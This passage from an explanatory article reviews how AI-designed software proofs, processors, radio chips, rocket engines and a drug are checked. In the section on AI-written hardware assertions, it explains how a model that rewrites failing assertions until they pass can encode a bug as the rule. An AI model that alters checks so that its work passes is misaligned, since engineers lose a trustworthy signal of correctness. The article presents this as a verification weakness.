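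Some larger projects have already succeeded. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), two researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions, plus the cost of rented servers. Claude worked for 2,153 hours, and the researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, some of them to choose or reject its approach. Ilya Sergey used Claude to prove a safety checker for the Move programming language correct in 27 working days. Without AI, the job would have taken an estimated five to six months. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that AI agents cut the cost of its assurance work by a factor of 20 to 40.

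AI has also made specifications faster and cheaper to produce. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that an AI system wrote and checked them in an average of 28 minutes and for $0.62 per program. People had needed five months to specify and verify one program that reads security certificates, though it may have been much harder than the average program in the study.

AI systems still can't prove everything. In *Vero*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs. Most of the specifications it missed required finding properties that held across many parts of a program and building a shared set of supporting proofs. Even one missing proof can matter if an attacker targets the part of the program it would have covered.

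The widest coverage so far comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so other tools had already searched them for bugs. The proofs cover only security properties, so a library could satisfy them and still give a wrong answer.

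*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that would take one person about 300 working years to read at 300 lines an hour. If the checker works, nobody has to read them, but someone still has to decide whether the theorems are the right ones. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two computer scientists took about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs, or about 4.4 hours each. At that rate, 1,000 such programs would take 4,400 hours. AI can now do most of the writing, but if people spent even half an hour confirming each specification, they would still need 500 hours.

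## A processor designed by an AI agent in 12 hours

Developers can often release a fix for a software bug the day it is found, as Lean's did in July 2026. The circuits of a finished chip can't be fixed this way, so designers have to find nearly all their mistakes before manufacture. The start-up Verkor tried giving chip design to an AI agent called Design Conductor. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that the agent turned a 219-word requirements document into a complete processor layout in 12 hours.

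The processor, VerCore, follows RISC-V, a public standard that defines a set of instructions and what each must do. It works on 32-bit whole numbers and can multiply them but not divide them. The requirements set a goal of 1.6 billion clock ticks per second (1.6 GHz) and a limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction on average. The finished design reached 1.48 GHz. Verkor compares its performance to a 2011 laptop chip's.

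### From requirements to layout

| Stage | What the agent produced | How it checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Design proposal | A written plan for each part of the processor | Another session of the agent reviewed the plan |
| Hardware code | Code that states what each part stores and computes at every clock tick | Tests of each part, then whole programs |
| Gates and wiring | A network of logic gates, with a position for each gate and a route for each wire | Reports on whether every signal arrives before the next tick |
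| Layout | A file of the shapes that a factory would print | The same timing reports, for the final wiring |

The agent went through these stages many times. If a signal arrived too late, the agent changed the hardware code and repeated the later stages. Human teams dread such changes just before manufacture because they undo finished work and can add new bugs.

The timing reports also corrected the agent's misunderstandings. An ordinary program runs one line after another, but most parts of a circuit work at the same time. The agent once wrongly reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, and the measured delays exposed the mistake.

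The agent was less reliable at meeting goals that the requirements didn't state. It sometimes produced a much slower processor when the requirements left out the limit on clock ticks per instruction. With the limit included, the agent added a tick counter to its tests and used the counter to meet the target.

### Why a bug in a finished chip costs so much

A factory prints a chip in layers, using a set of patterned plates called *masks*. A set for one of the newest manufacturing processes costs more than $30 million, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin's *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a follow-up on the agent's later designs. A bug in the circuits can mean paying for new masks and waiting for another manufacturing run. If customers already have the chips, the company may have to replace those too. Software can sometimes work around a hardware fault, but it can't repair the circuit, and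 the workaround often makes the computer slower.

Chip companies therefore spend more money and time on checking than on design. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) puts checking at 60% to 70% of the cost and schedule of chip development. At their busiest, projects average more than 14 checking specialists and about 12 designers, and the designers spend about half their time checking too.

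### How the agent checked its own design

Before writing any hardware code, the agent reviewed its plan by tracing examples through it, one clock tick at a time. For the multiplier, it traced seven situations, such as two multiplications in a row and a branch to another part of the program during a multiplication. It found no critical problems, two major concerns and three minor ones, and approved the design "with minor concerns". Such a review can catch mistakes early, but the same AI system had made the plan and reviewed it.

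The agent then wrote tests for each part of the processor and fixed the code until they passed. As with the tests on the healthcare platform, if the agent misunderstood what a part should do, the tests could contain the same mistake as the code.

The next check used Spike, an established program that imitates a RISC-V processor on an ordinary computer. The agent ran the same software on Spike and on a simulation of VerCore, then compared the values each one stored. The software included MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, and CoreMark, a standard speed test. This method is called differential testing, and Amazon uses it to check Cedar. Because Verkor's agent did not write Spike, VerCore and Spike were unlikely to contain the same error from a misreading of the RISC-V specification.

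Spike helped reveal a serious bug in an early version. VerCore works on up to five instructions at once. While it carries out one, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that. When an instruction makes the processor jump to another part of the program, the processor must discard the instructions waiting behind it so that they don't run. Engineers call this *flushing*.

In a test program, the instruction at address 2008 was a jump to address 2020. (Addresses and values here are in hexadecimal, or base 16.) According to Spike, one step should have stored the value 3224 in register x2, one of the processor's small storage slots, but VerCore stored 300C in register x5. The agent turned its log of 403 signals into a table, followed the jump through the processor, and found that the instruction just after the jump, at address 200C, still ran. That instruction adds 1000 to its own address,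 which explains the 300C.

### What the test programs would not exercise

Almost any program would have exposed this bug, because programs jump constantly. Suppose instead that flushing failed only when a jump came while the processor was waiting for a multiplication. MD5 could still run correctly because it uses no multiplication, and CoreMark, which does multiply, might never jump during that wait. The agent's review traced one example of a branch during a multiplication by hand, but that doesn't cover every way the two could overlap.

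Ordinary test programs are also unlikely to cover:

- invalid instructions, which normal programming tools don't produce but an attacker might;
- long waits for data from memory, which the agent's traced example of a simple multiplication assumed would not happen;
- rare pairs of numbers that give a wrong answer.

Krishna and colleagues report no measure of how much of the design the tests exercised.

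Spike predicts only what instructions should do, so it can't reveal physical faults. A wire that carries too much current may wear out after years of use, even if every program ran correctly in simulation. Engineers check the layout separately for such faults.

Differential testing is harder when the design and the reference are not meant to match exactly. In the follow-up, Krishna and colleagues describe VerTQ, a design that helps run AI language models with less memory. To save space, it calculates less precisely than the software reference in some places, so small differences are normal. The agent had to trace each one to its cause. Most were acceptable compromises, but one came from a bug in a unit that calculates exponentials, which the agent might have missed if it had ignored small differences.

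The agent also tested VerTQ with only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, because it had too few servers for longer simulations. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more computing power would allow tests with 32,000 tokens. The shorter test could miss a fault that appears only in long texts.

### Simulated but not manufactured

VerCore existed only in simulation when Verkor announced it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. Verkor planned to publish the design and demonstrate it on a reprogrammable chip, but nobody appears to have manufactured VerCore or published an independent check of it since. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a manufacturing process that no factory runs. The researchers estimate that taking such a design to production would require five to ten human experts.

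The closest thing to a replication is *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, in which Hsu, an independent researcher, used publicly available Claude models to design similar RISC-V processors without a multiplier. The processors passed all 40 standard tests, both as hardware code and in simulations of the final gates. The AI use for four runs would have cost $9.80 at public prices, so designing a chip can now cost far less than the masks needed to find out whether it works.

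Hsu's comparisons checked which instructions ran and in what order, but not every value those instructions produced. The standard tests check their own answers, so a wrong value could go undetected only where no test checked for it. Hsu's comparisons were still weaker than VerCore's, which included the stored values.

In ten earlier runs, Hsu found an average of 2.8 bugs per run in the hardware code. This is one of the few available bug rates for processors designed by AI agents, but it counts only the bugs that were found. About 0.3 bugs per run would remain if the checks caught 90% of them, and 2.8 would remain if the checks caught half.

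Performance figures from simulation also call for caution. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite, a processor designed by AI agents, delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler processor in tests before manufacture. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning.

### Checking 2^64 multiplications

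VerCore's multiplier takes two 32-bit numbers. Each has 2^32 possible values, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, or about 18 quintillion. Testing a billion pairs per second would take:

2^64 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1.84 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

For two 16-bit numbers, the same test would take about four seconds.

Sampling covers almost none of the possible inputs. In the follow-up, Krishna and colleagues describe a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit *floating-point* numbers, a format that allows fractions. The agent tested it on 918,000 examples, about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs. If all the examples had been random and none had failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 300,000. The agent also deliberately included difficult cases, which makes the test stronger than a purely random one, but only for the kinds of difficulty it knew to look for.

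A *formal equivalence check* can cover all the pairs without trying them one by one. A tool connects the new multiplier and a trusted one to the same two inputs, treats the inputs as unknowns, and looks for values that would make the outputs differ. It either finds such a pair, which engineers can use to reproduce the bug, or proves that none exists.

Large multipliers can be too hard for a tool to handle in one piece, so engineers often divide the proof. VerCore has a Booth-Wallace multiplier, which combines two well-known shortcuts. For a common version of this design, the proof could have three steps:

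1. The circuit rewrites the second number in base 4, using digits from −2 to 2. The number 7, for example, becomes 2 × 4 − 1. Each digit depends on only three neighbouring bits, so there are eight cases to check. Algebra then shows that the digits always add up to the original number.
2. The circuit multiplies the first number by each digit, which takes only doubling and changing signs, and combines the results in a network of small adders. Each adder takes three bits and gives their total as a two-bit number, so again there are eight cases. If every adder keeps the total the same, the whole network does too.
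3. The network leaves two numbers, and an ordinary adder combines them. Induction, which the proofs about lean-zip also used, shows that this adder works for numbers of any length.

Together, these steps cover every pair. Krishna and colleagues do not report an equivalence check for VerCore's multiplier, and even a successful one would not verify the rest of the processor. The flushing bug could occur in a processor with perfect arithmetic, because the processor correctly performed a calculation it should have skipped.

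### The Pentium division bug

The chip industry learned the value of such proofs from an expensive mistake. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that a computer with Intel's Pentium processor, which had gone on sale the previous year, was giving slightly wrong answers to some divisions. The Pentium divided floating-point numbers using a table built into the chip, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0.

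Intel estimated that the bug affected about one in nine billion random divisions, and that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, calculated that some users could encounter it every 24 days. The two companies made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and how often.

A test of 918,000 random divisions, the number of examples Design Conductor used for its adder, would have had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the Pentium bug. Intel would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance.

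Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. After public criticism, it agreed in December 1994 to replace the chip for anyone who asked, and recorded a cost of $475 million. Every chip made from the same masks had the same five wrong entries, which made the bug the simplest kind of common-cause flaw.

After this, chipmakers began to prove arithmetic circuits and algorithms correct as well as testing them. In 1995, Intel's competitor AMD worked with researchers on a machine-checked proof of the division method in its K5 processor. Intel began to use formal proof regularly to check its arithmetic units. For the Core i7, released in 2008, proof was its main way to check the part of the processor that carries out instructions. Proof was practical for these circuits because mathematicians agree on what division means. It is harder to write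 a complete specification for the parts of a chip that control what happens next.

### Assertions for AI-written hardware

Engineers can also check a design against many smaller rules. In hardware, an *assertion* can state how a circuit must behave over time, such as "after a jump, the next instruction must not store a result". A verification tool then tries to prove that the circuit obeys the rule for every permitted input. Writing good assertions takes time and expertise, so researchers have asked AI models to write them.

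*Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026) describes SVApshot, a system that writes assertions from existing hardware code. An AI model reads the code and proposes assertions until it runs out of new ones, and a verification tool tries to prove each of them. If the code violates an assertion, the model rewrites the assertion, up to five times. The proven assertions record how the code behaves, and engineers can test later versions against them. Making this record took about an hour on average and cost about €0.50.

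The researchers tried SVApshot on 14 pieces of hardware code. For a multiplier, the assertions from GPT-4.1 mini reached 98.9% coverage, an estimate of how much of the design's behaviour they examined. Those from Llama 3.3 70B reached only 1.8% for the same multiplier. For a unit that handles branches, GPT-4.1 mini's assertions reached just 42%. That gap is worrying because VerCore's worst reported bug was in how it handled a jump. Newer models will probably write better assertions than these two, which were already old by late 2026.

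The record exposed a mistake by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers had asked to reorganise a unit that decides which of two requests for a memory address to handle first. The model confused two of the unit's states and changed an output at the wrong time. An assertion from the original version then failed, showing where the behaviour had changed.

This method assumes the original code is correct, a weakness Homs and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an engineer had used it on VerCore while flushing was broken. The AI model might have written the correct rule, that the instruction after a jump must not store a result. The verification tool would have found that the code violated this rule, and the model would then have tried to rewrite the rule to match the code, perhaps as "the instruction after a jump always stores its result". If somebody later repaired the processor, the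 repaired code would have violated the new rule, so the repair would have looked like a bug.

In the multiplier test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 115 assertions, and 64 did not pass at first. It rewrote 30 of those so that they passed. The original versions of those 30 were probably mistaken or lacked some assumption about the inputs if the multiplier was correct, but if it had a bug, some of them might have correctly described what it should have done.

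Engineers can avoid this problem by deriving assertions from the requirements instead of the code. For VerCore, the natural source would be the RISC-V manual, which existed before the design. Homs and colleagues used the code because written specifications are often incomplete and AI models can struggle with their tables and timing diagrams. Engineers can also combine the two methods, using assertions from the manual to check whether the first version is right and assertions from the code to detect accidental changes afterwards.

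Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that AI-written assertions, tests and proofs in general may all pass without fully expressing what the designer wanted. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2024 meeting of chip and AI researchers who wanted to combine AI with conventional methods. One of their examples was an AI-assisted design system that relies on G-QED, a technique for finding logic bugs quickly. The report also warns that unreliable AI in testing can itself lead to security breaches.

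As with software, people can't review chip designs as fast as agents produce them. In the follow-up, Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the limits on speed, power and size before the agent starts. Engineering tools can measure all three, but a reviewer couldn't tell from those measurements that the processor had run an instruction it should have discarded.

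## Radio circuits and rocket engines accepted on test results

Engineers can compare a processor with a reference that gives the right answer for every instruction. Nobody can write such a reference for a radio circuit or a rocket engine, so engineers simulate the design, build it and measure how well it works. The first measurements can show good performance, but they don't reveal wear or a hidden dependence on laboratory conditions.

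### Searching for a shape that works

Phones, car radars and satellites contain chips that send and receive radio signals. At very high frequencies, the shape of the metal on such a chip matters as much as the transistors, because a current in one piece of metal affects the pieces near it. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjust it until the simulated circuit does what they want, which can take a skilled team months.

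At the end of 2024, researchers at Princeton University and IIT Madras, an engineering university in India, published in *Nature Communications* a faster way to design wireless chips. They specify the behaviour they want, and software searches for a shape that produces it, an approach called *inverse design*. They built and measured several designs, including a broadband amplifier. James (2025), in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*, describes the work as a way to cut design time and cost.

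A smaller example, an antenna with two connections, shows how the method works. In Karahan, Shao and Sengupta's *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas* (2024), the antenna is a grid of 12 × 12 squares, each either metal or empty. That allows 2^144 shapes, or about 2 × 10^43. The researchers found good ones in four steps:

1. They simulated about 428,000 shapes by solving the equations of electromagnetism, 300,000 of them with a fast method and 128,000 with an accurate one.
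2. They trained a neural network on the results. For any shape, it predicts how much signal each connection reflects and how much passes between them, at 81 frequencies.
3. A *genetic algorithm* took about 4,000 shapes, scored them using the network's predictions, and combined and altered the best to make the next 4,000. It repeated this 100 times, which took about two minutes.
4. The researchers built antennas from the resulting shapes and measured them.

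One search therefore scores about 400,000 shapes, almost as many as the researchers simulated to train the network. They avoid nearly all of that simulation for each antenna after the first. In one design, both connections worked at 27.5 GHz (27.5 billion cycles per second) with more than 15 decibels of isolation, so at most about 3% of the power passed from one to the other.

The same group had used a similar method to design part of an amplifier. Liu, Karahan and Sengupta report that the amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, a wider range than any comparable silicon amplifier at the time. Its maximum output varied between about 47 and 89 milliwatts across that range.

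Several groups have since extended this work. In August 2025, Princeton University announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a project led by Kaushik Sengupta, the senior researcher on the 2024 study (*Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*). By Sengupta's account, summarised in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, a newer system uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI that also generates pictures, to produce a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. Another team used deep learning to design an amplifier for lower frequencies. The prototype delivered about 25 watts from 1.9 to 2.5 GHz, varying by only about 7% (Zhou, 2026, *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*).

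### What people cannot understand about the shapes

When the 2024 study came out, Sengupta said the structures looked random and humans could not really understand them, although they could work better than conventional ones. Nobody can look at a grid of apparently random squares and explain what it does or how a larger one would behave, as an engineer can with a spiral in a circuit.

The physics is understood, however, so anyone can put the shape into an electromagnetic simulator and compare the prediction with measurements of the real chip. If the two agree across the whole frequency range, there is good reason to trust the simulator about that shape, even if no one can explain the result.

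Chip designs made without machine learning can also lack an explanation. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes one such method, from the University of Southern California. It starts with a simple shape, adds or removes one square of metal at a time, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change if the circuit improves. A commercial factory has made some of the resulting chips. Vinay Chenna, who developed the method, and Hossein Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for almost 30 years, both say they can't explain why the designs work so well.

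Running a full simulation after every change is slow, so this method takes days rather than minutes. A neural network is faster but introduces another source of error. The search looks for the shapes with the best predicted performance, and some of these will be shapes that the network has overrated. If the network badly overrated only one shape in 10,000, a search through 400,000 would include about 40 such shapes, and they could easily rank above the good ones. Such errors can arise because neural networks estimate new cases from similar ones and so often miss sharp changes. In *K-TRAIL*, Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026) give an example in which adding one square of metal to a layout substantially changed how it passed signals. They therefore run the full simulator at several points during the search and again at the end.

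A full simulation corrects the network's mistakes only for the conditions that engineers simulate, so they also have to check the shape with slightly thicker metal, at a lower supply voltage and at a higher temperature. Some automated methods already do this. *Fully Automatically Synthesized mm-Wave Low-Noise Amplifiers for 5G/6G Applications* (2025) describes one that allows for variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature while it designs the circuit.

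Wear needs a separate check because an amplifier that will fail early can still pass every performance test when new. If a randomly shaped piece of metal also carries the amplifier's steady supply current and has one narrow neck, the current can gradually push metal atoms out of the neck until it breaks, a process called *electromigration*. Under the usual model, a wire's life falls with the square of the current density, so a neck half as wide lasts about a quarter as long. The network described above predicts only how a shape handles signals, so the search does not penalize narrow necks unless engineers add a rule against them.

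### A circuit that depended on its own chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a search that produced a circuit that depended on something nobody had specified. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 of the small logic units on a reprogrammable chip.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm but no simulator. A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto a real chip, played the tones and scored the output. Thompson left out the clock that normally synchronizes a digital circuit, so the search could use any physical behavior of the chip. After a few thousand generations, one circuit could tell the tones apart perfectly.

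Some units had no wired path to the circuit's output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them, so they must have been affecting the others in some indirect physical way. The design also worked less well on another part of the same chip. It became unreliable outside a range of about 10°C, roughly the range of laboratory temperatures during the search.

The circuit met its specification, which was to distinguish two tones. Thompson hadn't required it to work on other chips or in a colder room, and every candidate had run on the same chip. A customer who tested the finished circuit in that laboratory would have found nothing wrong.

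The Princeton method gives some protection against this. Its search can exploit errors in the neural network or the simulator, but those errors show up when engineers measure the real chip, because the search didn't use that measurement. Thompson's experiment scored designs by measuring the real chip, so repeating those measurements would have added little. Testing on a second chip, or at another temperature, would have exposed the problem immediately.

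Thompson later ran searches on several chips at once, kept at different temperatures, and produced a circuit that worked over a much wider range of temperatures. But the designer has to think of each condition to vary, and a chip's age is much harder to vary than its temperature.

### How Noyron designs a rocket engine

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with software called Noyron. It calls Noyron a "large computational engineering model", but the software works very differently from a large language model. According to 3D ADEPT, a 3D printing trade publication, LEAP 71 writes engineering knowledge and rules of thumb about physics directly into algorithms. An engineer specifies requirements such as thrust and fuel. The software then calculates the engine's dimensions, cooling channels and other features, and produces a shape that a metal printer can make.

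Noyron also improves with experience, though it is unclear how much of this the software does by itself. Lin Kayser, LEAP 71's co-founder, told Fast Company Middle East that the work involves carefully setting rules while learning rocket engineering. According to *It took NASA decades to develop this special rocket engine*, the company used data from its first engine to develop Noyron 2.0. A program may have adjusted its own numbers, or engineers may have studied the data and rewritten the rules.

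Oversight is easier if engineers wrote the rule for the thickness of a chamber wall, because another engineer can read it, question it and correct it for every future engine. A mistake in the rule would be a common-cause flaw, but engineers would know where to find it, whereas nobody can look up the equivalent rule in a neural network.

The first engine, TKL-5, burned kerosene and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. LEAP 71 tested it in June 2024 at Airborne Engineering's site in England. *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* reports that the engine worked on the first attempt. According to Fast Company Middle East, the first firing was short and the second lasted 13 seconds.

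In December 2024, LEAP 71 fired an aerospike of similar size. An *aerospike* directs its exhaust along a central spike instead of through a bell, which helps it work efficiently at different altitudes. By early 2026, the company had also fired two methane engines, each with four times the thrust. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports less than three weeks from specification to ignition. The company had also designed an aerospike with ten times the thrust of the methane engines. Aspire Space (2026), the customer, announced in March that a manufacturer had finished it and that firing would follow later in the year.

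The firings happened, but much of what people know about them comes from LEAP 71, including the thrust figures, the combustion efficiency of more than 93% reported for a methane engine, and the claim that the engines had no direct human design input. That claim is fair for an individual engine's shape, but people wrote the rules that produced it. A company representative also told Davies, who writes for *TCT Magazine*, that Noyron now delivers "first-time-right" kerosene engines. The tests support this if it means that the engines ignite and reach the intended thrust at the first attempt, but the tests don't show how long they will last.

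### What short firings miss

After ten firings without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A company would need 299 firings without a failure to bring that limit below 1%.

The meaning of that 26% depends on which engines the company fired. Firing one engine ten times gives evidence about that engine, but wear from the first nine firings may make the tenth more likely to fail. Firing ten copies once each tests the design and the printing, but not wear. Firing ten different designs once each gives evidence mainly about Noyron. LEAP 71 has tested varied designs because it wants to perfect the model instead of any one engine, as Kayser explained in *It took NASA decades to develop this special rocket engine*. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes in the rules, but it leaves less evidence about the reliability of each design.

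The length of a test matters too. ESA's *Hot fire* (2023) describes a ground test of Europe's Ariane 6 rocket in which the main engine ran for seven minutes, as it would in a launch. *1 004 secondes de feu* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Blue Origin ran the engine for its New Glenn rocket's upper stage for 1,004 seconds in December 2026. A 13-second test covers about 3% of the Ariane engine's burn and 1.3% of the Blue Origin engine's. That is long enough to show that an engine ignites and runs steadily, but it could miss slow overheating.

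Starting and stopping cause a different kind of damage, called *fatigue*, in which repeated loads open and lengthen cracks even though a single load does no visible harm. During a firing, burning gas heats one side of the copper chamber wall while cold fuel cools the other. The hot side tries to expand, but the cold side holds it back. For a flat wall that can't bend, the resulting stress is roughly:

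stress = E × α × ΔT ÷ (2 × (1 − ν))

E is the metal's stiffness, α is how much it expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference, and ν is how much it bulges sideways when squeezed. With typical values for copper and a difference of 300°C, the formula gives a stress of about 425 megapascals. Hot copper alloys permanently deform at lower stresses than that, so each firing squeezes the wall a little and each shutdown pulls it back. After enough cycles, the wall thins and cracks. A 13-second burn and a seven-minute burn each count as one cycle. The number of cycles matters for Aspire Space because it plans to use its aerospike in a fully reusable spacecraft.

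Hot metal under a steady load also slowly stretches, which engineers call *creep*, and seals harden with age even if nobody uses the engine.

Copies of a design can also differ. A metal printer may leave a small pore in one engine and not in the next. If one print in 20 has a dangerous pore, there is a 60% chance that ten engines chosen at random will have none. A computer search for the best shape may increase the danger if it removes spare metal that would have made a pore harmless.

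Unusual conditions are the hardest to cover in tests because there are so many. A bubble in the fuel line, for example, might disturb the flame and start pressure waves that destroy the combustion chamber in less than a second. Engineers faced this danger in the 1960s with the F-1 engine, which powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. They set off small bombs inside the chamber during test firings and checked that the waves died away. They could test this rare event on demand only because they already knew that pressure waves were a danger.

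### Making years of wear happen in weeks

*Accelerated life testing* uses harsher conditions to make a product wear out faster. Electronics engineers often run chips hot, because many chemical and physical changes speed up with temperature. The *Arrhenius equation* gives the speed-up:

speed-up = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, measured from absolute zero, and k is a physical constant. E, the *activation energy*, measures how strongly the rate of damage depends on temperature. Suppose a chip normally runs at 55°C and engineers test it for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125°C. The amount of normal use this represents depends heavily on E:

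| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Speed-up | Normal use represented by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 22 times | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 | 78 times | 8.9 years |

Engineers have measured activation energies for well-known kinds of damage. If they use 0.7 but an unfamiliar kind of damage with a value of 0.3 destroys the chip first, they will think they have tested almost nine years of use when they have tested only nine months. In some transistors, fast-moving electrons do more damage when the chip is cold, so a hot test would understate that damage.

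Engineers test machines in a similar way, using pressure, vibration or rapid heating instead of constant heat. These tests can mislead, as they did with the Comet, the first jet airliner. It entered service in 1952, while its maker was still testing the cabin for fatigue. The maker repeatedly pressurised a section of the cabin, which failed at a window corner in September 1953 after about 18,000 cycles, far more than the number of flights any Comet had made. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,300 and 900 flights. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised it until the cabin tore open, after a total of about 3,000 real and simulated flights.

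The maker had used the test section for an earlier strength test at twice the normal pressure. That had slightly stretched the metal around the window corners, where the stress was highest, and made it more resistant to later cracks. The engineers knew about fatigue and had tested for it, but the aircraft in service hadn't been through that earlier strength test.

### Inspection and certification

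Airlines don't rely on tests alone, because mechanics can look for cracks before they become dangerous. To decide how often to look, engineers assume that a part already has a small crack and calculate how fast it will grow. Cracks usually speed up as they lengthen. Suppose that one starts at 1 mm, becomes dangerous at 20 mm, and grows on each flight by an amount proportional to the square of its length:

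growth per flight = length² ÷ 10,000

With lengths in millimetres, the length after n flights is 1 ÷ (1 − n/10,000).

| Flights | Length of the crack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 mm |
| 5,000 | 2 mm |
| 8,000 | 5 mm |
| 9,000 | 10 mm |
| 9,500 | 20 mm |

If mechanics can reliably find a 2 mm crack, they have 4,500 flights to catch it, and an inspection every 2,000 flights gives them at least two chances. If they can reliably find only cracks of 5 mm or more, they have 1,500 flights and could miss the crack on the same schedule.

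This calculation depends on knowing where cracks start and how they grow. Engineers have decades of experience with ordinary wings and turbine discs, but a computer-generated part may carry its highest stress somewhere unexpected. A printed engine also has cooling channels inside its walls that mechanics cannot see into. X-ray scans can help, but thick copper blocks much of the radiation.

Aviation certification combines these methods. US rules require a new type of jet engine to run for 150 hours on a test stand, much of it at high power. The maker must also show what happens when the engine sucks in birds or loses a blade, and must set a limit on the number of flights for parts such as turbine discs, whose failure could endanger the aircraft. Airlines must replace those parts at that limit, even if they look perfect. Testing alone can't establish the reliability required in aviation, so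 engineers also rely on what they know about the parts and how each can fail.

Even a certified engine can wear in ways that matter more than its makers expected. CFM International's LEAP jet engine, which is unrelated to LEAP 71, has been in service for about a decade. In July 2026, CFM International (2026) announced that regulators had certified more durable turbine parts for one version. The company expects the parts to double the time before an airline has to remove the engine in hot, harsh places such as the Middle East and India. Full production will not switch to the new parts until early 2027. GE Aerospace, one of CFM's owners, has also tested turbine parts for a future engine through more than 2,000 cycles of dust. Engineers can now test for this wear before delivery because they learned from earlier engines that dust causes it.

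Rocket engines don't have to go through the same process. US launch licences are mainly meant to protect the public, so they don't require a company to show that its engine will last, and a buyer who wants that evidence has to ask for it.

Going from specification to ignition in three weeks leaves no time for long durability tests on each new design. LEAP 71 could instead fire one engine until it fails, find the cause and correct the rule that set the shape of the failed part. The correction would then apply to every later engine. But the test would reveal only the kind of damage that destroyed that engine first. A larger engine, or one that burns a different fuel, may fail in another way.

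## Rentosertib, a drug designed with generative AI

A drug company has to test each new drug on people before selling it, whether a chemist or an AI system designed it, whereas a rocket company can sell an engine without showing how long it will last. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced tests of how AI-designed drugs fare in human trials. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it.

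### How AI chose the target and the molecule

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, called the *target*, and changing what it does. Insilico used AI to choose the target and then design a molecule for it.

A program called PandaOmics analysed scarred-tissue data, scientific papers and patents, and ranked proteins that a drug might act on. In late 2019 it led the company to TNIK, a protein that helps pass on signals involved in scarring and inflammation. Researchers had studied TNIK as a cancer target, but *AI Meets IPF*, the trial team's account on Springer Nature Communities, reports that nobody had previously tested a TNIK drug in people.

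A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules that might block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the molecules had to form bonds with one part of the protein and fill a deep pocket in it. Chemists still had to make and test the promising ones. Insilico makes between 60 and 200 molecules in a typical project. Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to choosing the final molecule. Insilico estimates that this stage usually takes the industry two and a half to four years.

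### Why nobody has to read the molecule

A chemist can see from rentosertib's structure how it is supposed to block TNIK, but not everything it will do in a human body, where it will come into contact with thousands of other proteins and the liver will turn it into other substances. The same is true of drugs that people design. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain.

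Medicine therefore relies on *staged exposure*, which means giving a new drug to a few people first and to larger groups only if the early results are good.

| Stage | Who receives rentosertib | What this stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Cells and animals | Whether it reduces scarring, and whether it is obviously poisonous |
| Phase 1 | Healthy volunteers (78 in the main trial, including those on a placebo) | How the body handles it, and common immediate side effects |
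| Phase 2a | 54 patients, for 12 weeks | Common side effects in sick people, and early signs of benefit |
| Phase 3 | A share of 320 patients, for 52 weeks | Whether it works, and less common side effects |
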